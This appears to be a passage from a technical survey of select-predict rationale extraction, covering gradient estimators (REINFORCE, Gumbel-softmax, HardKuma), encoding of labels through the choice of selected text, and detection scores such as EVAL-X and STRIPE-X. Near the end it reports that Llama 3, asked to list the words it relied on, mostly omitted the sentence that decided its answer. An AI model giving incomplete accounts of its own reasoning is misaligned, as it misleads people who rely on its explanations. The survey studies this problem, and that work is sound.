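
The uneven question-retrieval scores in Lei's thesis were an early sign of unstable training, although the runs also differed in settings. Jain and colleagues later found that results varied between runs that differed only in random seed.

When Jethani and colleagues tested INVASE, it did well with few features and badly with many. On artificial data with 11 features, at most about 3 percent of the features it selected were irrelevant. On images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, it selected largely the same pixels for every digit, and they concluded that it seemed to "optimize poorly in high-dimensions". This fits the T − 1 result, but the images and the artificial data differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that noise was the cause.

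A large length penalty can also make INVASE select no features at all. Sun and Wang (2022), in *Toward Causal-Aware RL*, attribute this to the difficulty of exploring different selections, and they start the penalty at zero and raise it during training. Noise may contribute, but another likely cause is that a fixed penalty applies in full from the first step, while a useful feature lowers the prediction error only after the predictor has learned to use it. Until then, even an exact gradient would push the generator to drop the feature.

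### A noisy gradient and a misleading one

The sampled gradient varies around the exact gradient of the expected loss, and averaging over more masks reduces this noise. But even the exact gradient can be misleading and push the generator towards poor features, because the loss measures how well the current predictor uses a feature rather than how informative the feature is. Sampling more masks or using better baselines and control variates does not fix this second problem.

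The digit experiment by Jethani and colleagues gives some idea of how much each problem matters. Their model, REAL-X, uses REBAR gradients and trains its predictor on randomly selected pixels, so the predictor doesn't adapt to the generator's selections. To isolate the effect of the predictor's training, they built a second model, BASE-X, which uses the same gradient method but trains its predictor on the generator's selections, as INVASE does. A separate evaluator, also trained on random selections, then classified the digits from the pixels each generator selected.

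| Model | Gradient estimate | Predictor learns from | Accuracy of own predictor (%) | Accuracy of evaluator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVASE | REINFORCE with baseline network | Generator's selections | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | REBAR | Generator's selections | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | REBAR | Random selections | 93.8 | 86.7 |

Changing the gradient method was associated with a gain of 6.6 points, and changing how the predictor learns with a gain of 29.8. The first comparison is less controlled, because INVASE was run using its authors' published code and may differ from BASE-X in other respects. On chest X-rays labelled as showing a normal or an enlarged heart, the gradient method made hardly any difference. The evaluator scored 52.3 percent with INVASE's selections and 51.7 percent with BASE-X's, both close to guessing.

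*Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (Storek, Subbiah and McKeown, 2023) describes how a generator comes to depend on the predictor's flaws. In each round, the generator picks the mask with the lowest expected loss, based on what it has learned about the predictor in earlier rounds. If the predictor has a bias that people wouldn't notice, the generator learns to exploit it.

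The six-word review shows how this can happen without any noise. Suppose the predictor has learned from early selections to output 0.9 whenever it receives "smells" and 0.5 otherwise. The correct output is 1, so including "smells" lowers the squared error from 0.25 to 0.01. Including "gorgeous" does not change the error but adds a length penalty. The exact gradient, calculated over all 64 masks, therefore raises the score of "smells" and lowers the score of "gorgeous". Sampling more masks would only bring the estimated gradient closer to this exact one, which reinforces the predictor's mistake.

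## Making word selection differentiable (2017 to 2020)

REINFORCE uses only one number from the predictor, the loss for the whole mask. But the predictor is a neural network, so backpropagation can calculate how that loss would change if any one word vector were slightly stronger or weaker. From 2017 onwards, many researchers trained generators with this information. To do so, they had to replace the abrupt choice between zero and one with a value that changes smoothly as the generator's weights change.

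### Moving the randomness out of the generator

A computer can sample the mask value for word t by drawing a number Uₜ uniformly between 0 and 1 and selecting the word if Uₜ is greater than 1 − pₜ. The generator does not affect Uₜ, so once Uₜ is drawn, the mask value is a deterministic function of pₜ. The only remaining obstacle to differentiation is that this function jumps from 0 to 1.

Two groups independently proposed the same smooth replacement in November 2016: Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*. Both start from a known way of sampling one option out of several. It adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution, −log(−log U), to the log-probability of each option and picks the largest sum, which gives every option exactly the right chance. The smooth version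 replaces "pick the largest" with a softmax, which gives every option a share between zero and one. With two options, only the difference between the two random numbers matters, and the formula becomes

M̃ₜ = σ((sₜ + log(Uₜ / (1 − Uₜ))) / τ), where sₜ = log(pₜ / (1 − pₜ))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), sₜ is the generator's score for the word, and M̃ₜ is a soft mask value that multiplies the word's vector. The temperature τ controls how close M̃ₜ comes to zero or one.

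Suppose the generator gives "amber" a probability of 0.7. Three draws of U give these soft values:

| U | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.988 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.000 |

At both temperatures, the soft value exceeds 0.5 whenever U is above 0.3, which happens 70 percent of the time. Rounding therefore recovers the original random choice. In the second row, without rounding, the predictor receives "amber" at 61 percent strength at the high temperature and at almost full strength at the low one.

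The gradient for the word's score is now a product of two factors:

(∂cost / ∂M̃ₜ) · M̃ₜ(1 − M̃ₜ) / τ

Backpropagation through the predictor supplies the first factor, which is specific to word t.

### Hard masks with soft gradients

Soft masks train the predictor on words at partial strength, although the finished model is supposed to either keep or drop each word. Jang and colleagues also describe a straight-through version, which rounds the mask for the predictor but calculates the generator's gradient as if the mask had stayed soft. In the second row of the table, at τ = 1, the predictor receives "amber" in full, but the backward pass still uses 0.61 × 0.39 ≈ 0.24 as the second factor of the gradient.

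This keeps unselected words away from the predictor during training. It also lets the generator learn about words it left out, because backpropagation can calculate how the error would change if a little of a missing word were added. The drawback is that the forward and backward passes use different masks.

### Less noise, but a different gradient

The soft mask removes the noise that REINFORCE had in the previous section's 100-word example. Each word there changes the loss by 0.02, and even with the best constant baseline, REINFORCE needed 99 masks to bring the noise down to the size of the signal, 0.005.

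If the loss changes in proportion to each soft value, the gradient for one word is 0.02 · M̃ₜ(1 − M̃ₜ)/τ, and the other 99 words don't affect it. At τ = 1 and a probability of 0.5, M̃ₜ equals Uₜ. The gradient from a single mask then averages 0.0033, which is larger than its standard deviation of 0.0015 but a third below the true gradient.

At τ = 0.1 the average is 0.00496, which is almost correct, but the standard deviation is 0.012, so it takes an average over about six masks to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. Most soft values are so close to zero or one that the second factor is nearly zero, and the few draws near the threshold supply most of the gradient. At low temperatures, halving τ roughly doubles the variance. Jang and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a high temperature and lowering it during training, though not to zero. Maddison and colleagues kept the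 temperature fixed and suggest trying values around 2/3 first.

This example favors the method because the words contribute independently and in proportion to their strength. A real predictor's response to a word at half strength can be a poor guide to its response at full strength. Suppose the correct rating is 0.8 and the predictor outputs 0.5 + 0.8m when it receives "gorgeous" at strength m. The squared error is 0.09 without the word and 0.25 with the full word, so the generator should leave it out. But the slope of the error at m = 0 is −0.48, so training pushes the generator to add some of the word. The error reaches zero at m = 0.375, a strength that a hard mask cannot produce.

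The soft gradient is correct on average for a model with soft masks, but biased for the model with hard masks that researchers want. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) says only that one "might hope" the soft model's gradient approximates the hard model's.

### Explaining an existing model

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, used the Gumbel-softmax to explain classifiers that someone else had already trained. Their generator selects k features, and a second network tries to reproduce the classifier's output from those features alone. If P(y | X) is the classifier's probability for label y, the two networks maximize

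E[Σ_y P(y | X) · log f(y | V ∘ X)]

where V is the soft mask. The aim is to find the k features that share the most mutual information with the classifier's output, meaning that knowing them removes the most uncertainty about it. The formula gives a lower bound on that quantity, up to a constant. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) adds that selecting for information about the true label requires more: the classifier's probabilities must be correct, and the second network must predict optimally from the selected features.

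To sample about k words, Chen and colleagues draw k soft vectors, each approximating a choice of one word from the text. They then take the largest of the k values at each position. Two draws can land on the same word, so the sample may contain fewer than k words during training. After training, the generator picks the k words with the highest scores. The user sets the length in advance and doesn't have to adjust a penalty weight.

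Chen and colleagues tested the method on a film-review classifier that was 90 percent accurate. Given only the ten selected words from each review, the classifier made the same decision as it did on the full review more than 90 percent of the time. People who read the ten words agreed with the classifier on 84.4 percent of reviews, not counting those they judged neutral. For a classifier that distinguishes handwritten threes from eights, 4 of 49 image patches were enough to reproduce 95.8 percent of its decisions.

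These are good results for short explanations, but they don't give the guarantee of a select-predict model, because the original classifier still reads the whole review when it decides. The ten words are enough to reproduce its decision, but it may not have relied on them.

Bao and colleagues applied the same technique to an actual select-predict model. They trained their attention system on beer rationales produced by a version of the 2016 model with Gumbel sampling. They give "fast and stable convergence" as the reason for the change but report no comparison with REINFORCE. Similarly, Chen and colleagues cite lower variance as an advantage but don't measure it in their experiments.

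### HardKuma: exact zeros without REINFORCE

A Gumbel-softmax value never reaches exactly zero, so a soft mask never fully removes a word. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) introduced HardKuma, a distribution that produces exact zeros and ones and still lets gradients through.

It starts from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, determine its shape, and the generator outputs a pair for every word. The probability that a draw is at most k is

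F(k) = 1 − (1 − kᵃ)ᵇ

This formula is easy to invert, so a uniform random number U becomes a Kumaraswamy draw through

k = (1 − (1 − U)^(1/b))^(1/a)

The next step stretches the range slightly beyond 0 and 1, from l to r, and the last step clips whatever falls outside:

t = l + (r − l)k

M = min(1, max(0, t))

Bastings and colleagues illustrate this with a = b = 0.5, l = −0.1 and r = 1.1. With these values, U = 0.1 gives k = 0.036 and t = −0.057, which is clipped to a mask value of exactly 0. U = 0.5 gives k = 0.563 and a mask value of 0.575. U = 0.9 gives k = 0.980 and t = 1.076, which is clipped to exactly 1.

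The stretching gives both end points a positive probability:

P(M = 0) = F(−l / (r − l))

P(M = 1) = 1 − F((1 − l) / (r − l))

In the example, these probabilities are 0.157 and 0.206, and the remaining 64 percent of draws fall between 0 and 1. The generator can concentrate the draws more by changing the distribution's shape. With a = 5 and b = 0.1, about 90 percent of draws are exactly 1.

Since M changes continuously with a and b, the gradient is unbiased for the HardKuma model itself. The generator learns from the prediction error only through words whose mask values are strictly between 0 and 1. When a draw clips to 0 or 1, a small change in a or b doesn't change the mask value, so that word gets no gradient from the prediction error.

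### Setting the length in advance

The 2016 model needed trial and error to reach a given rationale length. Bastings and colleagues replaced this with a target. A word counts as selected if its mask value is not zero, so when the generator treats words independently, the expected number of selected words is

E[length] = Σₜ (1 − P(Mₜ = 0))

Backpropagation can differentiate this sum exactly. A similar formula gives the expected number of switches between selected and unselected words, which is the 2016 penalty for scattered selections. In the beer experiments, each choice depended on earlier ones, so each term was calculated given the mask values sampled up to that point.

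They then trained the model on

prediction loss + λ · (expected share selected − target share)

Training adjusts the networks to minimize this quantity and adjusts λ to increase it, a method known as Lagrangian relaxation. If the target is 7 percent and the generator selects 10 percent, λ rises and increases the penalty for every selected word. If the generator selects too little, λ falls.

The 2016 independent generator also has an exact formula for length, so HardKuma isn't needed for one. But when Bastings and colleagues tried to use a target length with their REINFORCE model, training became unstable and the model sometimes selected every word. HardKuma still needed some tuning. In the beer experiments, the team chose the weight of the switching penalty from four values between 0.0001 and 0.0004.

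### HardKuma against the 2016 model

Bastings and colleagues repeated the 2016 beer experiment and built their own version of the original model. The table gives the percentage of selected words that came from a sentence about the right aspect.

| Model | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 model, published result | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| 2016 model, rebuilt | 94.8 | 95.1 | 80.5 |
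| HardKuma | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

The models selected 13 or 14 percent of the words for appearance and 7 percent for the other two aspects. The largest improvement was on palate, where 10.2 percent of the words HardKuma selected came from the wrong sentences, compared with 19.5 percent for the rebuilt model. HardKuma also predicted ratings more accurately when it selected little text, and its advantage shrank as the selections grew.

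HardKuma reached 45.8 percent test accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences with five sentiment classes, using about 40 percent of the text. The REINFORCE model reached 42.2 percent, and a model given the full text reached 47.4 percent. When both select-predict models were limited to about a quarter of the words, HardKuma dropped relatively more of the words annotators had labelled neutral.

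HardKuma clearly performed better in these tests, but no experiment changed only the gradient, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from less noisy gradients. HardKuma also allowed partial selections, used expected rather than sampled penalties, and adjusted its length penalty during training.

### A target for every sentence

In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020), Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues also found REINFORCE unstable and switched to the Gumbel-softmax. Their generator selects whole sentences, and both networks start from BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text.

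They control length with a target probability π, such as 0.1 if rationales should cover a tenth of the document. The loss is

prediction loss + β Σⱼ KL(pⱼ ‖ π)

where pⱼ is the probability of selecting sentence j, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far it is from the target:

KL(pⱼ ‖ π) = pⱼ log(pⱼ/π) + (1 − pⱼ) log((1 − pⱼ)/(1 − π))

The penalty term comes from the information bottleneck, which means keeping as little information about the input as possible while still predicting the label. With π = 0.1, a sentence with a selection probability of 0.1 adds nothing to the penalty, one at 0.5 adds 0.51, and one at 0.9 adds 1.76. Unlike a penalty on every selected sentence, this one doesn't push probabilities all the way to zero.

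But the penalty doesn't favor a decisive selection either. In a ten-sentence document, selecting one sentence with certainty and rejecting the other nine meets the 10 percent target exactly but incurs a penalty of 3.25, while giving all ten sentences a probability of 0.1 incurs none. The preference for one sentence over another has to come from the prediction loss. After training, the model takes the top-ranked sentences up to the target share, so the ranking matters more than the probabilities.

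Paranjape and colleagues compared this penalty with a more conventional one that applies only when the selected text exceeds the target. On the ERASER movie reviews, their method raised the label score from 81.8 to 84.0 and rationale F1 from 22.8 to 27.5. A model that read the full review scored 91.0 on labels. On beer reviews, rationale F1 rose from 49.3 to 53.1. The group chose the models' settings using agreement with human rationales on the development data, so these rationales didn't come from labels alone.

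### What a soft value can let through

A hard mask value carries at most one bit, because the word is either present or absent, but a soft value can carry more because it can take many levels. Suppose every review contains the word "the". A generator that has read the full review could pass on "the" at a strength of 0.2 for one star, 0.4 for two stars, and so on up to 1.0 for five. The predictor could then read the rating from the size of the word's vector, even though the word has nothing to do with the rating.

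The noise in the Gumbel-softmax makes such a code unreliable at low temperatures but not at high ones. If the generator's score corresponds to a strength of 0.6 at τ = 1, half of the draws fall between 0.33 and 0.82. At τ = 5, the generator can raise its score to compensate for the temperature, and half of the draws then fall between 0.55 and 0.65. Rounding these draws destroys the message, because the predictor then receives "the" in full 88 percent of the time.

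Maddison and colleagues observed this kind of loss in a network that predicts the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. At high temperatures, its units tended toward intermediate values, and performance dropped when hard choices replaced them. For two-way choices, a temperature of 1 or less prevents the soft values from clustering around an intermediate point, but intermediate values can still occur and carry some extra information.

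Soft masks also let the predictor train on text that the final rationale leaves out. The predictor can learn to amplify a word that the mask has reduced to 5 percent strength. Low training error is therefore weak evidence that the selected words are sufficient on their own, so researchers need to measure accuracy again with hard masks.

HardKuma blocks a word completely when its mask value is zero, so certification of exclusion holds for those words. At test time, the model uses the most likely outcome for each word: zero, one or something in between. If "in between" is most likely, it passes the word on at an average strength. A highlighted word may therefore reach the predictor at 40 or 80 percent strength. That percentage depends on the whole review, and a user who sees only the highlighting doesn't see it.

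### Was noise the main obstacle?

Lei suggested in his thesis that reducing gradient variance would make training more stable, and work in the following years largely pursued that idea. The resulting models could be trained with ordinary backpropagation, HardKuma improved on the 2016 results, and users could choose a rationale length directly.

Tests outside rationale extraction suggest that the Gumbel-softmax has a smaller advantage over a well-designed form of REINFORCE than over a simple one. On the digit-completion task with two-way choices, Jang and colleagues measured a loss (lower is better) of 72.0 for REINFORCE, 58.5 for the Gumbel-softmax and 59.3 for its straight-through version. MuProp, which adds a control variate to REINFORCE, reached 58.9. The gap between the Gumbel-softmax and MuProp was larger on models that generate digits, where their losses were 105.0 and 109.7.

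REINFORCE can also outperform soft choices. Maddison and colleagues compared the two on generating digits, using learned baselines for REINFORCE. REINFORCE had the lower loss for a network with two linear layers of random choices (92.9 against 102.1), but soft choices did slightly better with nonlinear layers (87.9 against 88.4). Which gradient works best depends on the network, so lower variance alone doesn't guarantee better results.

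Paranjape and colleagues give a more direct reason to doubt that noise was the main problem in rationale extraction. They trained a second version of their model with human rationales for 25 percent of the training examples. Rationale F1 rose from 24.9 to 54.0 on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, and from 42.7 to 63.9 on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Both versions used the Gumbel-softmax, so most of the improvement came from training the generator on human selections. On movie reviews the gain was only 0.7 points, and part of the gap on the other datasets may exist because several selections predict the label equally well.

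A smooth gradient also passes on the predictor's mistakes, as the exact gradient did with "smells" in the six-word review. Yu and colleagues later proved that the two networks can still get stuck in this way even with a better gradient.

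## When the selection itself gives away the answer (2019 to 2024)

A select-predict model can predict very well from a rationale that explains nothing. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) give a two-class example in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*. The generator reads the whole text and works out the class, then selects a single comma for one class and a single full stop for the other. The predictor only has to learn which mark goes with which class, and is then right whenever the generator is.

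The predictor received only the selected token, so the guarantee that it did not use the rest of the review still holds. But almost every review contains both marks, and neither is a reason for a rating, so all the information comes from which one the generator picked.

The code can take other forms. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes a generator that selects the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other. Zeros replace the unselected words, so the predictor can still see the selected word's position and tell the classes apart. Jacovi and Goldberg add a version in which the generator signals a default class by leaving out any evidence for the others. The 2019 paper calls such outcomes degeneration, while later papers mostly call them encoding.

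### Why the training cost favors a code

The 2016 training objective does not distinguish a rationale that explains the answer from one that only encodes it. Lei and colleagues asked only for rationales that are short, coherent and sufficient, and a single comma meets all three requirements if the generator uses it to signal the answer. The comma also incurs a smaller length penalty than a phrase. It can even lead to a lower prediction error, because it passes on a conclusion that the generator drew from the whole review, while a phrase contains only part of the evidence.

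Jethani and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty rises with the number of selected features, then the best solution selects at most one feature per input. In the proof, the generator classifies the input and assigns each class its own feature, and the predictor learns which feature stands for which class. The position of one selected word in a 145-word review can carry about 7.2 bits, more than the one bit needed to tell positive from negative.

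The argument also applies to uncertain labels. Each mask can stand for a set of class probabilities, and a long text has enough possible masks that the generator can encode its confidence as well as the label. The predictor then becomes a lookup table from masks to probabilities and doesn't use the words.

These results describe the best possible solution, which training may never reach. To reach it, the generator must first become a good classifier, and the predictor must learn the same code. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* suggests that a code is less likely to arise when the model predicts star ratings, because ratings give the generator more feedback than a binary label does.

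### Signs of coding in trained models

In the clearest case, Jethani and colleagues trained the method from *Learning to Explain* to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. Its predictor named the right digit 96.0 percent of the time. Given the same pixels, their separate evaluator, trained on random selections, was right 11.4 percent of the time, barely better than guessing among ten digits. One pixel's brightness gives very little information about the digit, so the predictor must have identified it from the pixel's position.

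The evidence from text is less direct. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* trained the 2016 model on short passages about a beer's appearance, with a penalty for selecting more than 20 percent of the words or more than three separate pieces. The model tended to select colour words, such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of these passages begin with the colour, so a generator could use some colours to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. Accuracy was 76.4 percent, compared with 82.3 percent with the full text. The researchers took this gap as a sign that the colour code did not carry over to new reviews.

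That reading is plausible but not certain. Colour has some bearing on how a beer looks, so the model may have relied on weak evidence rather than a code. The annotations on the full beer reviews couldn't settle such a case either, because a colour word nearly always comes from a sentence about appearance and so counts as correct.

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for codes by training a separate network on the masks alone, without the words. For the 2016 model, this network reached 69.1 percent accuracy on film reviews, where guessing gives 50, and 41.4 percent on news articles in four categories, where guessing gives 25. On a dataset of medical trials it did no better than guessing. They also counted punctuation marks, capital letters and words in the selected text. Predictions from these counts matched the model's decision on film reviews 57.8 percent of the time, compared with 51.2 percent for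 the same counts from the full text.

The masks contain information about the label, but as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the predictor uses it. Some of that information may be present without the selector having encoded the label, because a mask reveals the length of the text and reviewers may tend to put praise and complaints in different places. On a set of product reviews, the masks of a model whose two parts were trained separately were almost as informative as those of the 2016 model (58.4 and 60.8 percent).

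### A third player for the unselected words

When the generator uses a comma as a code, the real evidence stays in the unselected text. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* uses this to detect the code. It adds a third network, the complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the words that the generator did not select. The generator is trained to help the predictor while making the complement predictor fail.

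Let L_sel be the predictor's loss on the rationale and L_rest the complement predictor's loss on everything else. The generator minimizes

L_sel + λ_g · max(0, L_sel − L_rest + h) + length penalty + switching penalty

The second term is zero once the complement predictor's loss exceeds the predictor's by a margin h. One penalty applies only above a set number of words, and the other only above a set number of switches.

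Suppose there are two equally common classes, so guessing gives a loss of 0.69, and let h be 0.5. Under the comma code, the predictor's loss is close to 0. The complement predictor's loss is also close to 0, because it receives the whole review apart from one comma, so the term adds about 0.5λ_g to the generator's loss. If the generator instead selects all the evidence, the predictor's loss might be 0.1 and the complement predictor's 0.69. The term is then max(0, −0.09), which is zero.

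The researchers prove that a selection scheme minimizes this objective if it is sufficient, leaves too little evidence in the unselected text to predict from, and stays within the length limits. Such a scheme may not exist. If a review repeats its verdict five times and the limit allows only two of those statements to be selected, some evidence always remains unselected. The researchers also don't prove that training will find such a scheme when one exists, and the model still learns from sampled masks with REINFORCE.

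The table shows the results, in percent, for predicting whether a beer's appearance rating is high or low. A classifier given the full text was 87.59 percent accurate. The last two rows are for a generator that receives a predicted label as an extra input.

| Model | Accuracy, 10% of words | Precision, 10% of words | Accuracy, 20% of words | Recall, 20% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 model | 82.05 | 86.14 | 83.88 | 79.98 |
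| 2016 model with third player | 83.45 | 86.54 | 84.25 | 85.16 |
| Label-aware generator | 87.10 | 68.37 | 87.50 | 59.63 |
| Label-aware generator with third player | 86.16 | 85.67 | 86.86 | 79.40 |

Adding the third player to the 2016 model mainly improved recall, as expected from a penalty on leaving evidence unselected. Precision at 10 percent hardly changed, so coding was probably not a serious problem for that model on this task.

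### The risk of supplying a predicted label

The label-aware generator addresses a different weakness. A review contains many clues that support different labels, and a generator that selects words without first predicting the label may choose misleading ones. So the researchers first trained an ordinary classifier on the full text and gave its predicted label to the generator, which then had to select words that fit that label.

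They warned that this makes coding easier, because the generator no longer has to infer the label before signalling it. The results in the table support this warning. Without the third player, accuracy came within half a point of the full-text classifier's, but precision fell by almost 18 points. In one negative review, the selected text was ". looks", "no" and "no".

A second experiment used only the passages about appearance and limited rationales to about eight words. With the label-aware generator, a classifier trained on the unselected words was 85.8 percent accurate, almost as good as one trained on the full passages (87.1 percent), so hardly any of the evidence had gone into the rationale. Adding the third player lowered this accuracy to 73.6 percent. That is still far above the 51.3 percent the researchers measured when nothing was left over, and about the same as for the original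 2016 model (74.6 percent). But two evaluators who read only the unselected words guessed the label correctly less often with the full new model (58.0 percent of passages) than with the 2016 model (63.5 percent).

Zheng and colleagues object that a generator can meet the third player's objective and still use a code. It can select all the real evidence and add a cue, such as the first word for a positive label and the first two words for a negative one. The unselected text is then uninformative, as the objective requires, but the predictor may be using only the cue. The problem is also harder to spot because the fuller rationale looks reasonable. The cue uses up some of the length allowance and is less useful when the predictor has real evidence. But it can still lower the loss on reviews with mixed evidence, and nothing in the objective prevents it.

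### Competing generators for each class

The four researchers who proposed the third player also wrote the paper with the comma example, which tackles the code in a different way. In it, Chang and colleagues look for evidence for every class, like a list of pros and cons. For the positive class, one generator selects text from positive reviews, and another selects text from negative reviews. A discriminator receives a selection and estimates the probability that it came from a positive review. Both generators learn to maximize that probability, so the second learns to select text that makes negative reviews look positive. Another two generators and a discriminator do the same for the negative class.

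A generator can only select words that are present, which limits how well the second generator can imitate the first. Suppose commas appear in 90 percent of both positive and negative reviews. If both generators select a comma whenever they can, and the classes are equally common, the discriminator's best estimate for a comma is 0.5. The first generator gains nothing by selecting an uninformative token like this, because the second can copy it. Now suppose "gorgeous" appears in 30 percent of positive reviews and 5 percent of negative ones. The second generator can select it only in that 5 percent, so the best estimate for "gorgeous" is 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.86.

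Chang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which a text is an unordered collection of words that occur independently within each class. The first generator's best strategy in this case is to choose words that are more common in its own class, and among those, the set that gives the most information about that class. The assumption fails in real text whenever one word changes the meaning of another, as "not" does with "good". The proof also doesn't cover word positions, but the same reasoning should apply to a code that uses them, because every review has a first and a last word.

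The method has a slightly different purpose from the 2016 model. A user names a class and receives the best evidence for it, whether or not the class is correct. This evidence is useful for weighing a mixed review, but it doesn't by itself explain why a classifier chose one class over the other.

### Training the predictor on random masks

A code works only if the predictor learns it. REAL-X, the model by Jethani and colleagues, rules this out because its predictor trains only on random masks R, which include each feature with probability 0.5 regardless of the input:

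maximize E[log f(y | R ∘ X)]

The generator then looks for masks that work well with this predictor:

maximize E[log f(y | M ∘ X) − λ Σₜ Mₜ]

Because a random mask has no connection with the label, the predictor can learn only how the visible features relate to the label. Given only a comma, it should output roughly the overall share of positive reviews, so a generator gains nothing by selecting commas. The earlier digit results fit this account, since the evaluator did far better with REAL-X's selections than with those of INVASE and BASE-X.

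Jethani and colleagues also describe a subtler omission. To predict whether a patient with chest pain will die, doctors may first measure troponin, a marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, a heart scan is the most informative next test, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A jointly trained generator can read the troponin value and select only the relevant image. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which image it received, so the rationale omits a measurement that affected every prediction.

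On three artificial datasets with a feature of this kind, REAL-X selected it every time, while the three jointly trained models selected it in 24 to 62 percent of cases. But REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features, which made up as much as 10.7 percent of its selections on one dataset, compared with 1.3 percent for INVASE. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had an average rank of 2.29.

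### A definition of encoding

Until 2024, researchers recognized encoding mainly by example. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a general test for it.

A rationale contains two things: the values of the selected features, and the fact that the generator selected those features and no others. Let v be a set of positions and a the values that the input has there. The selection encodes if, for rationales that occur with more than zero probability,

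P(y | the generator selected v, and X_v = a) ≠ P(y | X_v = a)

The right side is what the words themselves indicate about the label, and the left side is what they indicate once we also know that the generator picked them. With the comma code, the right side might be 0.5 and the left side 1. The invented review of a film about Iran also meets the definition. "Disappointed" is moderate evidence of a negative review, but it is much stronger evidence if the generator selects it only after using "Iran" to decide that the review is negative.

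When the two sides are equal, the selected values contain everything the rationale conveys about the label. Puli and colleagues describe this as "what you see is what you get". A generator that always selects the same positions never encodes, because its choice doesn't depend on the input, but its rationales may be useless for other reasons.

Puli and colleagues use a small example with the same structure as the troponin case. Three fair coin flips produce a, b and c, each 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9, and if c is 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. A generator reads c and selects only the flip that the label depends on. Overall, a matches the label with probability 0.7, because half the time the label depends on b instead. When the generator selects a, the probability rises to 0.9. The increase comes entirely from c, which the rationale doesn't include.

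### Which scores detect encoding

One family of scores measures whether the unselected features still predict the label, much as the third player does. In the coin example, if c is 1 and the generator has selected a, the remaining b and c don't help predict the label. Puli and colleagues prove that the encoding selection gets the best possible result on two such scores. By the same reasoning, a complement predictor would do no better than guessing here, so the three-player objective need not penalize this selection.

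Another approach, EVAL-X, scores selections with the evaluator from the digit experiment, which learns from random masks. Puli and colleagues distinguish two levels of success for such a score. Weak detection means the selection with the highest score never encodes. Strong detection means every selection that encodes scores below every selection that doesn't. They prove that EVAL-X, measured as the average log-probability of the correct label, achieves only weak detection.

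They then propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is α times the mutual information between the label and the generator's choice, given the selected values. This information is zero exactly when the selection doesn't encode. The table applies both scores to the coin example, with α = 20 as in their experiments. The values are calculated from the probabilities above and are not published results.

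| Selection | Encodes? | EVAL-X | Mutual information | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and the flip that matters | No | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Only the flip that matters | Yes | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |

EVAL-X scores the non-encoding two-feature selection highest, but it scores the encoding selection above the non-encoding one-feature selection. A generator limited to one feature therefore maximizes EVAL-X by encoding.

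REAL-X has this problem because its generator is trained on the same kind of score. Puli and colleagues tested it on images in which a patch of colour determined which of two animal pictures supplied the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X selected the relevant animal and left out the colour on every image. On artificial data with a similar structure, it made the same kind of selection for at least 80 percent of inputs. Random masks stop the predictor from learning an arbitrary code, but a tight length limit can still reward the generator for leaving out a feature that guided the selection.

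*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* is more critical of EVAL-X and reports that simple methods for encoding the label can achieve optimal scores. This is compatible with the proof of weak detection because the proof assumes a perfect evaluator and uses log-probabilities, while the original EVAL-X metrics use accuracy and a ranking measure. A selection can let the evaluator pick the right label every time without conveying everything the full text does.

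A generator can give away the answer by selecting words that suggest the right label but describe something other than what is being judged. A review might call the film "not great" and the reviewer's day "terrible". A generator that has already classified the review as negative can select "terrible", and an evaluator will also classify that word as negative.

STRIPE-X relies on trained models to estimate several probabilities, and errors in these estimates can make a selection seem to encode the answer when it doesn't. The right α also depends on the selections being compared. Puli and colleagues chose 20 because it separated known cases correctly.

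They also applied the score to rationales from the language model Llama 3, which is not a select-predict model. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and one for a film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. They prompted the model to select every word it had relied on. In more than 70 percent of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below the −0.69 that marks encoding in this test.

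### What people take a highlight to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the trouble lies partly in how people read highlighted text. Some readers take it as a summary and assume the model first picked out the important parts, then decided from them. Others take it as evidence and assume the model decided first, then marked the text that supports its decision. Both readings are reasonable, and people produce both kinds of highlights themselves.

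A select-predict model does not guarantee that the selected text is either a summary of the input or evidence for the decision. The model selects text before it predicts, which suggests a summary, but the generator that selects the text may already have determined the answer, in which case the decision was not based on the selected text. The text may not be evidence either, since it could be just a comma, which supports no answer. Jacovi and Goldberg think the text could safely be read as a summary only if the generator had no access to the task, and they knew of no such model.

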